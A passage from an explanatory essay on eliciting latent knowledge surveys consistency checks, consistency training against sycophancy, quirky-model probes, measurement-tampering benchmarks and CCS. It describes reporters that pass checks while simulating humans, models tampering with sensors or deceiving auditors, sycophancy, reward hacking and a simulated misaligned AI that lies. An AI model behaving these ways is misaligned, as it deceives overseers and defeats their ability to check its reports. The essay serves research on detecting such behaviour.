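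Demski points out that the reporter always looks for its instructions in the same place, whereas an honest one should look in different places for different questions. Designers might penalise this, but a predictor may not keep facts in fixed places. If it recorded claims in the order it came across them, even an honest reporter would have to search widely, and making a small, realistic change to the state would be difficult. Adding random noise might erase the instructions, but the reporter could repeat them in many places, and the noise could also spoil genuine changes that an honest reporter had made.

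### Strange correlations

Christiano and colleagues also give an example in which no single answer looks wrong and the only evidence is how often the answers occur together. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. For some plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 2% of cases.

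Some of these plans share an innocent-looking feature, X. For example, X might be repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and so help a program take over the camera. The predictor accounts for this and assigns a 49% probability to tampering, given X. A person can notice X but doesn't see its significance, and leaves the probability at 1%. The predictor and the person both give the vault a 1% chance of stopping the robber.

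In 10,000 runs with X, the predictor forecasts tampering in 4,900 and a successful defence in 100. It treats the two as independent, so it forecasts both in 1% of the 4,900, or 49 runs. The diamond looks safe in 4,900 + 100 − 49 = 4,951 runs. A direct translator reports the predictor's figures of 49% tampering, 1% safe and about 0.5% both.

The human simulator interprets the same 4,951 reassuring videos as a person would. In 10,000 runs, the person would have expected 100 cases of tampering and 100 successful defences, including 1 run with both, and therefore only 199 reassuring videos. Someone who sees one of these videos therefore gives tampering and a successful defence a probability of 100/199 each, or about 50%, and gives both together 1/199, or about 0.5%. Over 4,951 videos, that is about 2,488 cases of tampering and 2,488 successful defences, including about 25 runs with both. In the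 other 5,049 runs the diamond visibly disappears, so neither event happened.

The simulator's totals are 25% tampering, 25% safe and 0.25% both. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for the last figure, but that is the probability the person assigns after seeing a video in which the diamond looks safe, and only about half of the runs produce such a video. If the two events were independent, both would happen in about 6% of runs (25% × 25%), so by either figure the simulator reports them together far too rarely.

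| Source of the figures | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's expectation before seeing any video | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |
| A reporter that credits X with protecting the diamond | 1% | 49% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The simulator's answers are anti-correlated because tampering and a successful defence are rival explanations of the same video. If the vault stopped the robber, that explains the video, and the probability of tampering returns to 1%. If the vault failed, only tampering can explain why the diamond still seems to be there.

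A person who reasons this way makes no mistake about any single video. If reassuring videos were as rare as the person expects, the many runs in which neither event happened would cancel the anti-correlation, and the totals would match the table's first row. But the predictor supplies the videos and the person's model interprets them, and the two disagree about how common the videos are. With the numbers in this example, the simulator's figure for "both" equals the figure for independent events multiplied by

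P_human(looks safe | X) / P_predictor(looks safe | X).

This ratio is 1.99% divided by 49.51%, or about 0.04, so the simulator reports "both" about 1/25 as often as independence would imply. If a feature made reassuring videos rarer than people expect, the ratio would exceed 1 and the correlation would be positive.

A consistency check would have to determine which way the correlation should go before penalising it. It could run the reporter on many situations and record whether the reporter says that the plan has feature X, that tampering occurs, that the diamond is safe and that the diamond looks safe. The frequencies of the 16 possible combinations of answers show whether people expect too many reassuring videos or too few.

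Real events need not be independent. The vault might have enough resources to stop the robber or tamper with the camera, but not both, in which case an honest reporter would report a negative correlation between the two. Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator would report an even more negative correlation when reassuring videos are more common than people expect. But the check would then need a threshold for how much correlation to allow.

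The reporter in the last row of the table would pass. Its figures are the direct translator's with the two events swapped, as if X helped the vault stop the robber. It accounts for exactly the same number of reassuring videos, and its two events are independent. People who knew only that X makes the diamond look safe more often would have no statistical reason to prefer the true row.

Christiano and colleagues outline a general procedure with a similar effect. The reporter starts from human simulation and searches for features under which two of its answers would be suspiciously correlated. It then shifts those answers in the opposite direction without changing what they imply about the video, and repeats this until the penalty is low enough. This reporter could even appear more consistent than the direct translator, because the direct translator's honest answers would contradict real errors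 in people's model of the world. Christiano and colleagues had "very little idea" whether this problem was fatal to consistency checks.

### Whether a reporter can learn to look consistent

Most of these counterexamples rest on one general reply, that penalizing inconsistent answers trains a reporter to look consistent. Christiano and colleagues reduce the matter to whether a dishonest strategy exists that passes the checks and, if so, whether a reporter can carry it out with less computation than honest translation would take.

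The exchanged figures for X are a small example of the kind of strategy they suspect always exists. It is harder to tell whether such a strategy takes little computation. An ordinary human simulator considers each situation separately, but under these checks its answer in one situation has to fit its answers in others, and it may not know which others people will look at. If they choose 5 situations at random from 1,000, there are about 8 trillion possible groups. Answering honestly might then be the easiest way to keep its answers consistent.

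Results in complexity theory give this hope some support. When a questioner with little computing power interrogates a far more powerful system that may be lying, the system can often work out the most convincing thing to say. If the questioner instead interrogates two such systems that cannot communicate, telling the truth is their best strategy for a much wider range of problems, because each has to give answers consistent with the other's without knowing what the other was asked. A reporter that answers separately about randomly chosen situations is in a similar position to these two systems.

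However, most of the computation needed to look consistent depends on the person's model of the world, which may be tiny compared with the predictor's. To fake the right correlations, the reporter must also know where the person's expectations about the videos are wrong. Finding this out by running the predictor many times could take more computation than translation. Christiano and colleagues suggest using a model of intermediate size instead. If the person's model has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. Assuming that computation per run is proportional to model size, a million runs of the intermediate model would take 1/500,000 as much computation as one run of the predictor.

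The shortcut is incomplete because an intermediate model would miss some attacks that only the predictor can identify, so it could not adjust the answers about them. It may not need to catch them all, since a rough estimate of the person's largest errors could be enough to remove the most conspicuous correlations. The argument does not establish how much correlation would remain, which depends on how the three models differ.

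Christiano and colleagues think it quite possible that some consistency check would give direct translation a large computational advantage. Even a smaller advantage could help, because a reporter that used direct translation as a shortcut for part of its work would at least contain a translator that people might extract. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center also doubted that penalties on behaviour would be enough, but said the most plausible surprise would be a check that made deception computationally hard. The center expected such a check to need the AI's own help in computing the penalty.

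### Comparing several reporters

Some contestants proposed training several reporters on different data or from different random starting values, and keeping those that agreed with one another. But human simulators agree with each other too, so the original problem with agreement remains. The Alignment Research Center points out that the method can help only if some reporters are already direct translators, and that if training favours human simulators, rewarding agreement will tend to favour them further.

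For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest relying on disagreement between reporters instead. They would train a varied set of reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that works in training and fails later has most likely drifted towards simulating people, so a lone warning that no person would have given deserves attention. The method stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for being different. It also gives no warning if every reporter simulates people.

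### When no efficient test exists

All of these proposals assume that training could find a direct translator if the rewards favoured one. The Alignment Research Center's next line of research, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tries to detect whether a diamond looks safe for the normal reason or because of tampering. This work led to the worry that two processes can differ completely and still be too hard to tell apart.

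The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the worry with prime numbers. A number n passes Fermat's test for a smaller number a if aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Primes pass for every a. Most other numbers fail after a few choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor, all divide 560. Someone who knew only Fermat's test would mistake 561 for a prime, just as someone who had only the video would mistake a diamond that only looks safe for one that is safe.

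Mathematicians have efficient tests that exclude Carmichael numbers, so primes are not an example of processes that nobody can tell apart. The post offered no such example, but gave only about a 20% chance that distinct processes can always be distinguished well enough to rule out tampering. If they cannot always be distinguished that well, a better penalty would not help. Training can reward a reporter for rejecting the Carmichael number 561, but the reporter will not learn to reject Carmichael numbers in general if training cannot find a test that excludes them.

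## Varying whose belief is at stake and how much the judge knows

A second way to separate truth from predicted belief is to keep the facts fixed and change whose belief is at stake or what that person knows. Designers can change the opinion a prompt attributes to someone, the character a model answers as, or the information an evaluator has. None of these changes affects whether a statement about the world is true, but each can affect what the person believes.

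Suppose Ann has 0.9 credence in the false statement that 14 is the largest number that divides both 56 and 21, while Ben, who has checked, has 0.05. A probe that predicts the belief of whoever the prompt mentions would output 0.9 on Ann's prompt and 0.05 on Ben's, and an agreement loss would penalise it by (0.9 − 0.05)², or about 0.72. A truth detector would output 0 on both prompts and incur no penalty. Designers can apply this loss without knowing the correct answers, because they can add an opinion to a question without knowing whether it is correct.

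### Training a model to ignore a stated opinion

The Alice experiments used random opinions to test finished probes, while consistency training uses them to change the model itself. It mainly targets sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong.

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) ask a model a plain multiple-choice question and record its reasoning and answer. They then add a sentence in which the user suggests one of the options, and train the model to give the recorded response to the altered question. They choose the suggested option at random, so it is sometimes right. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, and the user's opinion would still influence its answers.

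They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 examples and tested it on new sets of questions. For most influences, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt favoured it than when the prompt was neutral. For "Are you sure?" and changes in order, they measured how often the model changed its answer. They gave a control model further training on its own answers to plain questions.

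| Influence on the model | Before training | Control | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An example in the prompt has a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The two options change places | 51% | 48% | 49% |
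| Average of the eight influences not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Training against one kind of suggestion also weakened several others, but wrong arguments kept most of their effect. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copies flawed steps from these arguments, while the other suggestions mostly draw it towards a particular option. The weak result on arguments matters for latent knowledge because people who are mistaken about a difficult question usually have reasons that seem good to them.

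*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares this method with one that penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the question with the opinion and the original model's activations on the plain question. The penalty covers only the final stretch of text that the two prompts share, because training on every position proved unstable.

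The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Model | No consistency training | Matching responses | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the same questions without an opinion changed by less than three percentage points in every case. But the two methods affected the model's activations differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to match responses, its activations on the two prompts moved further apart. A model can therefore learn to ignore an opinion in its answers while still representing it internally, where a probe might find it.

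Both methods also use the model's answer to the plain question as the training target. If that answer is that people use only a tenth of their brains, training reinforces it, even in replies to a user who correctly objects. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe, and they avoided this by keeping only prompts on which the model already behaved safely. Filtering factual questions in a similar way would require knowing the correct answers.

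### When consistency makes deference worse

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency methods on models they had deliberately trained to behave badly. To create sycophancy, they trained models on greatest common divisor problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. A model could fit this data perfectly either by checking the arithmetic or by agreeing with the user. They then tested the models on wrong answers from users.

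Only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy, depending on the method. The same methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to suppress habits that are unstable across prompts and samples, and can strengthen stable ones.

They prove a version of this for methods that draw several answers and train on the one with the highest score, such as the answer in which the model is most confident. Selection makes a bad behavior more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it. Suppose a model confirms a wrong answer 40% of the time, and its confirmations always score higher than its corrections. With three draws, the method selects a confirmation unless all three are corrections, so the rate rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If confirmations always scored lower, the rate would fall to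 0.4³, or 6%. In their experiments, though, selection explained less of the overall effect than training models on their own outputs did.

Consistency training can also hide an opinion's influence without removing it. The model is trained to respond as if the user had made no suggestion, so its response need not mention one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, looked at cases in which a suggestion still changed the answer after training. In these cases, models trained to match whole responses mentioned the suggestion much less often than the original models did.

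Imran and colleagues instead match only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Suppose it does so in 40% of its responses to the prompt with the suggestion and in 5% of its responses to the plain prompt. Each response to the first prompt receives the reward

−(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40),

where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is −0.21 for following the suggestion and +0.14 for not following it, whatever the reasoning mentions. On two open models, this reduced sycophancy on new kinds of suggestion at least as well as matching whole responses, and it mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention the suggestion. One of the models did mention the kind of suggestion used in training less often. The method needed only 64 training questions instead of 2,048, but it drew 128 responses to each version of each question.

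### One model, two characters

Consistency training changes how a model answers, so it doesn't show whether an existing model represents the truth separately from what a character would say. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob.

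Bob's errors follow a rule. In the addition data, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. In another dataset, he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. Mallen and colleagues made 12 datasets of this kind and trained eight language models on each, producing 96 quirky models.

A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same on her prompts and differ only on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's without further training. Probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output.

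They measured success by the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In the hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method, which used labelled contrast pairs, scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's. The best method therefore recovered about three-quarters of the gap:

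(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

Mallen and colleagues report 75%, from unrounded scores. Without the change from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89%.

Some of the prompts ask what the character thinks, such as whether Bob thinks a given city is in the northern hemisphere. If Bob is mistaken about the city, the correct answer to that question is arguably still the one he would give. The best method still recovered 92% of the gap on the hemisphere data, so the model seems to represent where the city is even when the question is about Bob's opinion.

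Label-free methods did less well. CCS and a method based on PCA each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Without the need for labels, they could also train on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, but this reduced recovery to 15% for CCS and 36% for the PCA method. They were also sensitive to wording. When Mallen and colleagues used a mixture of prompt wordings with one model, the share recovered by CCS fell from 67% to −1%, while the best labelled method fell only from 87% to 83%. In their favour, CCS and the PCA method rarely switched to following the model's output on Bob's prompts.

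Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers and applied them to Alice's prompts. The model's output switched to Alice's correct answers, but the probes' output did not, so information about Bob's rule seems to remain available even when the prompt never mentions him. A probe that always reported Bob's answer would give the same answer for both characters, so requiring agreement between them would not exclude it, but the labels from Alice's prompts would, because they record the correct answers.

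The same data can test methods that flag unusual processing without identifying the correct answer. Detectors trained only on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from hers with a score of up to 0.95. But a detector could achieve this by responding to the name. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes a harder version in which many names take Alice's role and many take Bob's, and no name appears in both training and testing.

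*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes reading out such knowledge by training a second persona inside the model, with access to the model's internal states, instead of using an external probe.

Quirky models are good evidence that a language model can represent the truth while giving somebody else's answer, but weaker evidence about the human simulator. Bob's rules are cruder than real human beliefs, and the researchers know the answers even to the hard questions, so a probe that tracked what a careful, well-informed person would say could score as well as one that tracked what the model represents as true.

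### Describing the evaluator

Developers can also vary how good the evaluator is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes adding a description of the evaluator to every training prompt, including any bias or carelessness in the feedback. After training, developers would describe an ideal evaluator in the prompt, hoping that the model has learned to fit its answers to the description and will give the answers such an evaluator would want.

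The first experiment concerned political bias. Every training response took one of four editorial perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and none was neutral. One version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained with the correct description of the perspective attached to each response, a second with no description, and a third with descriptions in random order. In testing, the prompt described an unbiased evaluator, a perspective that had never appeared in training. An AI grader compared the responses to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides.

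The model with correct descriptions treated the two sides evenly in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% without descriptions and 49.4% with shuffled ones. The original model, with the unbiased instruction and no further training, reached 82.0%, although it refused more often. The correct descriptions undid a little under half of the damage from the biased data. The AI grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training responses, which may have affected the scores.

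The second experiment is closer to ELK. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B has to say whether the user is correct. The prompt gives the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, which sets the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. Training used levels from 33% to 100%, and the main test used 0%.

| Stated suggestibility | Reward for rejecting a wrong answer | Reward for accepting it |
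|---|---|---|
| 0% (testing only) | 1 | 0 |
| 33% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 67% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.5 |

Without the description, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer earn the same reward on average, because the reward for accepting is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. With the description, the model can earn more by rejecting wrong answers below 67% and accepting them above it. Honesty therefore earns more in half of the training range. The test at 0% uses a new number, but the behaviour it tests for had earned more reward at nearby levels in training.

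Averaged over nine runs, the model accepted wrong answers at a rate of 21.6% with correct descriptions, 47.9% without descriptions and 47.6% with shuffled ones. These rates appear to be shares of all questions, since the original model's rate of 47.4% and its accuracy of 52.6% add up to 100%. About half of the users' answers were wrong, so the original model must have accepted nearly all of the wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 51.5% without descriptions to 73.8% with correct ones. These averages combine six runs that learned to use the description with three that remained sycophantic.

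Both experiments show that a description can change which evaluator a model tries to satisfy, but they cannot show whether the model reports its own knowledge or simulates a better evaluator. A person can add one-digit numbers correctly, so an honest answer matches a prediction of what a strict human evaluator would accept.

### Measurements that may have been tampered with

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built tests in which the evaluator's information is sometimes wrong. Each example has several measurements of one outcome, and a model learns to predict them. Every measurement matches the outcome in a trusted set of easy examples, but in an untrusted set the measurements may all be positive even though the outcome did not occur. No single measurement is known to be reliable on every example, but people know which examples are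 easy enough to trust.

One of the four datasets consists of short Python programs that model the SmartVault. The vault is a list that contains a diamond, and some lines of code protect it while others try to rob it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because earlier lines added an equally hard rock and rewrote the functions that report shine and description.

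A model that only predicts measurements is like a human simulator whose only evidence is the sensor readings. It should give the same output for this program as for one in which the diamond is safe. Roger and colleagues score a method by how often it rates a genuine success above a fake one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

Their simplest method trains the model on the trusted examples and relies on it to generalise. Another uses untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, which suggests that somebody tried to tamper and partly failed. It trains a probe to separate these from examples with no sign of tampering, then applies the probe where all the measurements are positive. A third tries to remove the predicted observations directly and keep the truth. It finds the direction in the activations that separates examples where all the measurements are positive from the rest, removes that direction,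 and trains a probe for the outcome on what remains.

On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. On stories about an AI system that either earns a profit or deceives its auditors, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some methods ranked fakes above genuine successes. On a dataset about whether computer programs are correct, the baselines did better than the more elaborate methods. The models did poorly on that task even when researchers trained them on the correct answers, so the poor results there are weak evidence about tampering.

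The probe for tampering depends on attempts that fool only some of the sensors. If every attempt in the SmartVault fooled all of them, the measurements would never disagree, and the probe would have no examples to learn from.

An accompanying post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, calls tampering detection probably the most important and tractable class of ELK problems. A commenter objects that people cannot build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want advanced AI to do. The objection seems right for questions such as whether a long-term policy will work, where there may be nothing to measure for years. The benchmarks are more relevant to tasks such as programming, where people can run many tests and would mainly worry that the system had tampered with the tests.

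In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the researchers later compared the problem with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. They argued that tampering detection is more likely to work than the general approach, though solving the general problem would be more valuable.

A later method trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled examples but confidently disagree on some unlabelled ones. *ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) reports that this method performs strongly on tampering detection. If one classifier learns "the diamond is there" and another learns "the sensors are positive", the cases where they disagree are suspicious, but people still need some way to choose between the classifiers.

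### Errors that every judge shares

Varying the judge removes only the part of a belief that differs between judges. Suppose judge j's credence in a statement x is

b(x, j) = s(x) + d(x, j),

where s(x) is common to all the judges and d(x, j) is particular to one of them. A probe that outputs s(x) gives the same answer whoever the prompt mentions, so it has no agreement penalty. If Ann, Ben and everyone else gives 0.9 to the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, changing the judge leaves the output at 0.9.

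Adding an invented person who denies the claim to the prompt would not help separate truth from predicted human belief, because one dissenter hardly changes what most people believe. Varying the evaluators would not help either, because they cannot give feedback based on information that none of them has.

Extrapolating to an ideal evaluator is meant to overcome this limit. Suppose the owners of the SmartVault train a reporter on judgements from people who have seen one, two or five cameras, then ask it what an ideal evaluator would answer. When a theft fools one camera but not two, the judgement changes from "safe" to "stolen" as the evaluator sees more, and the reporter can learn that more cameras lead to better answers. A theft that fools every possible camera is judged "safe" however many cameras the evaluator sees, so the training data contains no trend towards "stolen" for such thefts.

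The reporter could model the ideal evaluator as someone who has seen every camera, or as someone who knows where the diamond is. Both interpretations fit all the judgements based on one, two and five cameras, but they give opposite answers about the undetectable theft. The first interpretation makes the reporter a better-informed human simulator.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* considers the related objection that a model may use the description only to infer which real evaluator it faces, and so ignore a hypothetical ideal one. The paper replies that a model otherwise uncertain about its evaluator will probably give the description some weight, but leaves the question open. Even a model that took the description at face value would have to work out what an ideal evaluator knows.

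Better evaluators would not solve the problem either, because the impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues holds even if every evaluation during training is correct. The proof covers any training strategy that does not favour one system over another when both perform optimally under every change in conditions.

Their weather example shows how training can then produce a system that simulates the evaluation. When the system's wind gauge jams, it always reads "no wind", but the developers check the system's answers against a second station. A capable system learns to disregard the jammed gauge and infer the wind from its other measurements. It could be reporting its best estimate of the wind or predicting what the second station will record. As long as the second station works, both kinds of answer earn the same reward, however often the first gauge jams.

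## Using human ignorance and a few known answers to choose between candidates

A search inside a model may find both its own belief and its prediction of human belief without revealing which is which. In December 2022, alongside the paper on CCS, Burns argued that choosing between them would take very little further information, and that some of it could come from questions people cannot answer. It could also come from questions that people have since settled.

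### A short list of candidates

Burns expected a language model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. Representing whether a statement is true, and whether a person would believe it, should often help the model predict text, but representing whether Bill Gates would believe it should rarely help unless the prompt asks about him.

If there are only a few such features, a method like CCS could list them all by searching repeatedly for a low-loss feature uncorrelated with those it already had, until it found no more. Picking out the model's own belief would then take only a little information. Burns expected to need one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024, would make little difference.

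The plan works only if the model's own belief is on the list. Burns argued that it would be by imagining a prompt containing questions too hard for any person, each followed by the correct answer. A model that could answer similar questions should continue the prompt correctly, and representing whether each earlier answer was true would help it do so. Burns gave a 75–80% chance that very capable language models would represent truth in this way, or would need only easy changes to do so. But Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like what a human would say is true, in which case searching them would return a list without the model's own belief.

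The search could also miss truth when the model does represent it. Suppose truth and human belief agree on 90% of a set of yes-no questions, and "yes" is the answer half the time under each. Their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a search that had already found human belief and required the next candidate to be uncorrelated with it would reject truth. The search would accept truth on a set of questions where the two disagree half the time, but designers do not know which questions those are.

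### The confidence test on four statements

Burns suggested choosing between human belief and the model's belief by using questions that a superhuman model can answer but people can't. On such a question, the human-belief feature should be near 0.5, while the model's belief should be close to 0 or 1. Designers would only need to know that people have no opinion on the question, not what the answer is.

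The confidence term of CCS can serve as this test. For a coherent credence, the term is the square of the smaller of the probabilities given to a statement and its negation. The table applies it to the four statements used earlier, for which truth and human credence both had zero consistency penalty. The last column is for a feature that follows human belief where people have an opinion and gives the correct answer where they have none.

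| Statement | Truth | Human credence | Yes-or-no prediction of what people would say | Human credence, with the correct answer where people have no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice floats on water | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| The Moon is larger than the Earth | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| The number of hairs on Napoleon's head when he died was even | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
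| **Total** | **0** | **0.265** | **0** | **0.015** |

The question about Napoleon's hair accounts for 94% of the penalty on human credence, and the misconception about brains accounts for less than 4%. The penalty depends only on confidence, so a credence of 0.9 adds the same amount whether the statement is true or false.

Training can almost remove even the small penalty on the misconception. Tripling a CCS probe's weights and constant cubes the odds it gives. An output of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 729 to 1, and the penalty falls from 0.01 to about 0.000002. Odds of exactly 1 to 1 stay the same, so the penalty on the hair question remains. But if people lean slightly towards one answer, large enough weights can turn that lean into a nearly certain output.

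The hair question would not work in practice, because no model can answer it either. A direct translator would report 0.5 and get the same 0.25 penalty as the human. The method needs questions that the model can answer and people cannot. Telling which blog post a man wrote comes close, since human readers in the study by Wen and colleagues did only a little better than guessing.

A feature could also record which answer people would give rather than how sure they would be. Someone who has to guess whether the number of hairs was even will still choose an answer. A feature that predicted this choice with certainty would receive no penalty on any of the four statements, so the confidence test could not distinguish it from truth.

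People can also be confidently wrong on the questions where the two features disagree, as with the misconception about brains. Burns answered that designers choose the test questions, so they can avoid these cases. Designers can use questions on which people have no opinion to identify the feature that predicts human belief, then discard it and use the other feature on all questions, including those where people hold misconceptions.

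That answer assumes that each feature follows the same source on every question, but the feature in the table's last column does not. It passes the test on the hair question and still repeats the misconception. Human raters could easily reward such an answerer, because it never contradicts them and gives a definite answer when they have none.

Confidence is also an unreliable sign that a model knows something, because the methods Canavan and colleagues tested assigned about as much confidence to political claims with no factual answer as to maths problems.

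### How many truth-like features there are

Farquhar and colleagues rejected the idea of a short list. They expected a model that predicts internet text to benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, believers in superstitions, and famous people. They also pointed out that language models can represent many features at once.

In a post about the same work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues described a failed attempt to find such features. They built a set of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and checked whether CCS would discover those beliefs. CCS produced mostly inconsistent and inaccurate probes. The cause may have been a bug, a model that was too weak, or a mistaken hypothesis. Most of the team still gave a 90–95% chance that CCS can find other people's beliefs, and one member gave 75%.

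There is better evidence that models can track several points of view. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes probes on two fairly small models that separately decoded what a story's protagonist believed and what was true in the story. Later work found that irrelevant changes to the prompt disturbed models' representations of other people's beliefs more than their representations of the facts. A check for agreement across prompts might therefore exclude some of these beliefs. But larger models represented beliefs more reliably, so the check may exclude fewer of them as models improve.

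A network may also need few dimensions to keep track of many agents. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences produced by simple interacting programs. The networks kept a separate estimate of each program's hidden state. A joint estimate for ten programs with three possible states each needs 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions, but separate estimates need only 10 × 2 = 20. The result supports Farquhar and colleagues only indirectly, because the networks estimated the programs' hidden states rather than what the programs believed about the world.

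Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) is the most direct attempt to count the candidates. Roger ran CCS twenty times, each time requiring the new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly across the twenty probes, and on UnifiedQA it was 92% for the first and 91% for the second. Combinations of these probes often worked too. If each probe can be in or out of a combination, there are 2²⁰ possibilities, about a million, so Roger concluded that choosing among them takes at least 20 bits.

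Burns replied that what matters is how many of these probes give different answers. Suppose every true statement has the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each activation on its own then classifies every statement perfectly, so there are as many perpendicular probes as there are activations, but they all express one feature. Roger's data fit this picture in one respect, since neither CCS nor a labelled probe did better than guessing once the direction between the average true and the average false statement was removed.

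Burns's reply is convincing about these twenty probes, but it does not show that the list of features is short. Roger used only datasets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90% accuracy, and people can answer most of the questions in those datasets. A probe for truth and a probe for human belief would give nearly the same answers on these questions, so they would look like one feature.

### A feature for what a misaligned AI would say

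Burns also considered a model that represents what a misaligned AI would say, meaning an AI whose aims conflict with its developers' aims. The confidence test would not exclude this feature, because such an AI could know as much as the model and answer just as confidently.

Suppose the search has found both features but designers do not know which is which. They can still see where the two disagree, and those are the questions on which the misaligned AI lies. Burns's idea was that a liar has to keep track of its lies, so part of the model's activations would represent when the simulated AI is lying. The activations behind the simulated AI's feature would then predict the disagreements more accurately than those behind the model's own belief, and designers could use this difference to tell the two features apart.

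The sketch assumes that the simulated AI represents its lies, which Burns hoped designers could force it to do, and that it does not adapt to the test. It also assumes that all the AI's false answers are deliberate, because an honest mistake need not leave such a trace. Designers must also be able to tell which activations belong to which feature, though both features are in the same network. Even if these assumptions hold, the method does not help with predicted human belief, since people with misconceptions are usually sincere.

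### How many verified answers it takes

Other evidence can come from hard questions that events, proofs or experiments have settled. Suppose a search has produced K candidates, of which one is always right and each of the others is wrong on a share d of questions. A wrong candidate answers n randomly chosen questions correctly with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The chance that any wrong candidate survives is therefore at most (K − 1)(1 − d)ⁿ. Keeping this below 5% requires

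n ≥ ln(20(K − 1)) / −ln(1 − d).

| Number of candidates | Bits | Answers needed if the others are wrong on 30% of questions | If wrong on 10% | If wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 29 | 299 |
| 8 | 3 | 14 | 47 | 492 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 28 | 95 | 988 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 48 | 161 | 1,678 |

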